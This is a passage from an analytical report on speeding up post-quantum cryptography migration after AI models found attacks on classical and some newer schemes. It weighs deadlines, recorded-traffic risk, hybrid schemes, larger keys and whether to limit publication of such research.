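| Most sensitive US government systems, key exchange | End of 2030 | 40% |
| Most sensitive US government systems, signatures | End of 2031 | 50% |
| Remaining US government systems | End of 2035 | 90% |
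| Those that migrate at the historical pace | 2034 to 2044 | About 80% to 100% |

Several of these dates are new. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports that in March Google recommended a 2029 deadline, a year earlier than most organizations had planned. In December, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 because of AI-accelerated research. NIST (2026) told organizations to speed up, starting with high-risk systems, and Soghoian says it will soon set earlier dates for retiring the old algorithms.

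The doubter's 20% estimate for RSA and elliptic curves corresponds to finishing at the end of 2028, and the worried writer's 70% estimate corresponds to finishing at the end of 2033. Both estimates could be too low, because the December findings make an early break more likely than a late one. But attackers may not have the method as soon as someone discovers it. If they got it two years later, the chance for a system finishing in 2030 would fall from 40% to 20%.

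The seriousness of the threat also depends on how much the attack costs to run. Valsorda suggests that the government's phrase "immediate and widespread" may describe an attack that only a few organizations can afford now. Such an attack would endanger those organizations' targets now, and everyone else if it became cheaper.

Part of the migration has already happened. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73% of human connections to Cloudflare's network used post-quantum key exchange by December. That figure covers only the connection between a visitor and Cloudflare. Cloudflare opens a separate connection when it needs to fetch a page from the website's own server, and GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) puts the share of those servers using post-quantum key exchange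 at about 15% in September. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the first counts requests and the second counts servers. If the busiest websites are among the 15%, most traffic may be protected on both connections.

Signatures are further behind. The connections in the 73% still rely on classical certificates, and Cloudflare only aims to be ready to issue a new kind by the end of March 2027. Signatures are also harder to replace gradually. Post-quantum key exchange benefits every connection where both the browser and the server support it, but a device that still trusts even one old signing key will accept a forgery made with that key.

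### Traffic that attackers have already recorded

Migration protects only what people send afterward. Chrome turned on post-quantum key exchange by default in 2024, so almost all web traffic recorded before then depends on RSA, classic Diffie–Hellman or elliptic curves for its secrecy.

Michele Mosca, who co-wrote the 2025 survey on quantum computers, has a rule for deciding when to start migrating. If the years a secret must last plus the years migration will take exceed the years until a break, some secrets will come out too early. For example, if a hospital finishes migrating in 2031 and its records must stay private for 20 years, the records it sends just before finishing are safe only if nobody breaks the old scheme before 2051. Finishing in 2027 would move that date to 2047, but the records it sent in 2026 would be as exposed as before.

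The owners of recorded data can still limit the damage a little by changing any password or access key that crossed the network, but they can't change a diagnosis or the name of an informant.

### Seven responses

| Response | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Faster migration | Engineers' time, and outages if people rush | The new lattice schemes hold |
| Hybrids of different mathematics | More data at the start of each connection | Both halves don't fail together |
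| Algorithms that engineers can swap quickly | Redesigned software and some new hardware | A warning comes in time, and a sound replacement exists |
| Larger keys | Slower calculations | The attack gets much harder as keys grow |
| Infrastructure without public-key encryption | Intermediaries that everyone must trust | Every family of public-key encryption may fail |
| Limits on publication | Outsiders can't check the findings | Attackers won't soon find or steal them |
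| Limits on research | Defenders learn of weak schemes later | Rivals stop too, or are far behind |

Migration has the broadest support. Paoletto lists eight companies that endorsed the government's call, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. The White House's cyber office estimated in 2024 that moving federal systems, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035. Rushing would add to the cost and can take important systems offline. Soghoian fears a repeat of the Y2K upgrade, when the world corrected its computers' dates before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, calls the migration a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. That seems right for most organizations. They can begin with key exchange, because the software is ready and every month of delay adds to the recordings.

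A hybrid reduces the doubter's estimate of the risk by a larger factor than the worried writer's. Using the figures above, and assuming that the two halves fail independently, combining ML-KEM with an elliptic curve lowers the doubter's chance of a break from 2% to 0.2%, but the worried writer's only from 20% to 12%, because the worried writer expects the curve to fail anyway. The real benefit is probably smaller, since an AI able to break one half is more likely to be able to break the other. A quantum computer would also break the curve. CIRG therefore has a good reason to recommend a wider choice of standards and hybrids whose halves rely on different mathematics. ML-KEM with Classic McEliece would be such a hybrid, but a McEliece public key is at least 261,000 bytes, more than 200 times as much as a browser sends in the common hybrid. That is tolerable for a VPN that connects once a day,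 but a lot to send on every visit to a website.

The NSA used to advise against hybrids. Valsorda points out that the agency's December advisory accepts the common one, and takes this as a sign of how rushed the agency is.

Cryptographic agility, the ability to swap algorithms quickly, is the only response that helps against attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it doesn't work where engineers can't change the algorithm. Sabin notes that some equipment keeps the same protections for its entire life. A satellite or an electricity meter bought this year without post-quantum signatures may need early replacement, so purchasing rules may do more good than later upgrades.

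Larger keys are the easiest stopgap for systems that can't migrate yet. Suppose an attack removed a third of the bits of security from every elliptic curve. P-256 would fall from 128 bits to about 85, which the state's machine could break in a year. P-384 would fall from 192 to 128, which the machine still couldn't break. But if longer keys slowed the attacker no more than they slowed the owner, as with Shor's algorithm against RSA, no convenient key length would be enough.

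The world would need Pimpale's proposal to distribute keys through several intermediaries only in the worst outcome, where lattice-based and code-based encryption fail along with the older schemes. Even the worried writer should put the chance of that happening by 2036 below 20%. Writing and testing a standard now, as Pimpale recommends, would be fairly cheap, but requiring people to use it while public-key encryption still works would create the surveillance risk without a comparable benefit.

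### Whether to slow the research

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to limit publication of their December findings. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography, and they have tightened security around their most capable models. In their joint statement, they agree with Goldwasser that slowing the research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

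Goldwasser accepts that laboratories should sometimes delay a disclosure so that others can assess it and prepare, but she objects to slowing discovery. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attacks and review, and that a pause would stop this scrutiny without making any scheme stronger. She also argues that nobody can keep mathematical ideas inside one country or a few laboratories.

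The case for restraint rests on theft and timing. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the laboratories' work, and notes that the companies are responsible for their own security. Finding an attack can also be much faster than defending against it. Claude took about 60 hours to find its attack on HAWK, while migration takes years, so an extra year without an attack could be very valuable to defenders.

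The delay from a pause depends on how far behind the other laboratories are. If Chinese models trail American ones by the 90 days that one of Reuters' sources mentioned, even a long American pause would delay a Chinese discovery by only about three months. That delay lowers each chance in the migration table by 2.5 percentage points. With a two-year lead, a pause would lower most of them by 20 points, and the case for it would be much stronger.

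The research has also helped defenders. Cloudflare brought its deadline forward by two years, which lowers its chance in the table from 30% to 10%. On these assumptions, that is a much larger gain than a 90-day delay, though it covers only one company's systems. Cloudflare acted without needing the companies to publish their methods. This supports Goldwasser's position of continuing the research while being careful about disclosure.

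Her argument is weaker for elliptic curves than for lattices. People already have to replace the curves, so defenders would learn little from a faster attack on P-256 except that they should hurry, while a thief could use it immediately. Finding a flaw in ML-KEM now, before more of the world depends on it, would be far more useful. Laboratories could therefore stop refining attacks on schemes that are being replaced and work on testing the replacements. The new safeguards could hinder this work, because ML-KEM is itself widely used cryptography. Unless laboratories exempted independent cryptanalysts, only their own staff could use the best models to test it.

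Someone also has to decide which findings stay secret. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them, in what amounts to "a secret regulatory regime". He approves of this as proactive. Barrett reports that the NSA disputes having asked companies to pause code-breaking research. Soghoian, who is more suspicious of the agency, thinks the US government's formal process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws is tilted toward secrecy, and he doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions. Their participation is a sensible condition for any limit on publication, since an agency that reads other countries' messages benefits when a weakness stays unknown.

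### Whether the defenses against quantum computers are enough

Moving a system from RSA to ML-KEM makes it safer whether a quantum computer or an AI breaks RSA. RSA and elliptic curves account for 83% of the doubter's expected harm and 69% of the worried writer's, so the existing migration plan addresses most of the money at stake on either view. The plan could not prevent all of that harm, because much of it could happen before migration ends.

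The plan is weakest where AI differs from quantum computing. Its final deadline of 2035 suited quantum computers, whose progress engineers could follow, but a mathematical break may come without such warning. The plan also relies heavily on structured lattices, which were chosen for their resistance to quantum computers and may be less resistant to new mathematics. They account for 29% of the worried writer's total, and moving to them faster doesn't reduce that part. AI is therefore mainly a reason to finish the existing plan earlier and to have a second kind of mathematics ready.

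The plan doesn't fix software flaws, and the engineers who would carry it out are often the same ones who patch software. A company that postponed security patches to replace its certificates would usually be making a mistake, since attackers are exploiting software flaws today. New cryptographic code can also introduce bugs.

But the two jobs overlap more than they compete. For both, an organization needs to know what software it runs and be able to update it quickly. Since April 2025, for example, new versions of OpenSSL, the library behind many web servers, have offered the hybrid key exchange by default. An administrator who installs a current version gets the latest security fixes and stops producing traffic that someone could record now and decrypt after a future break.
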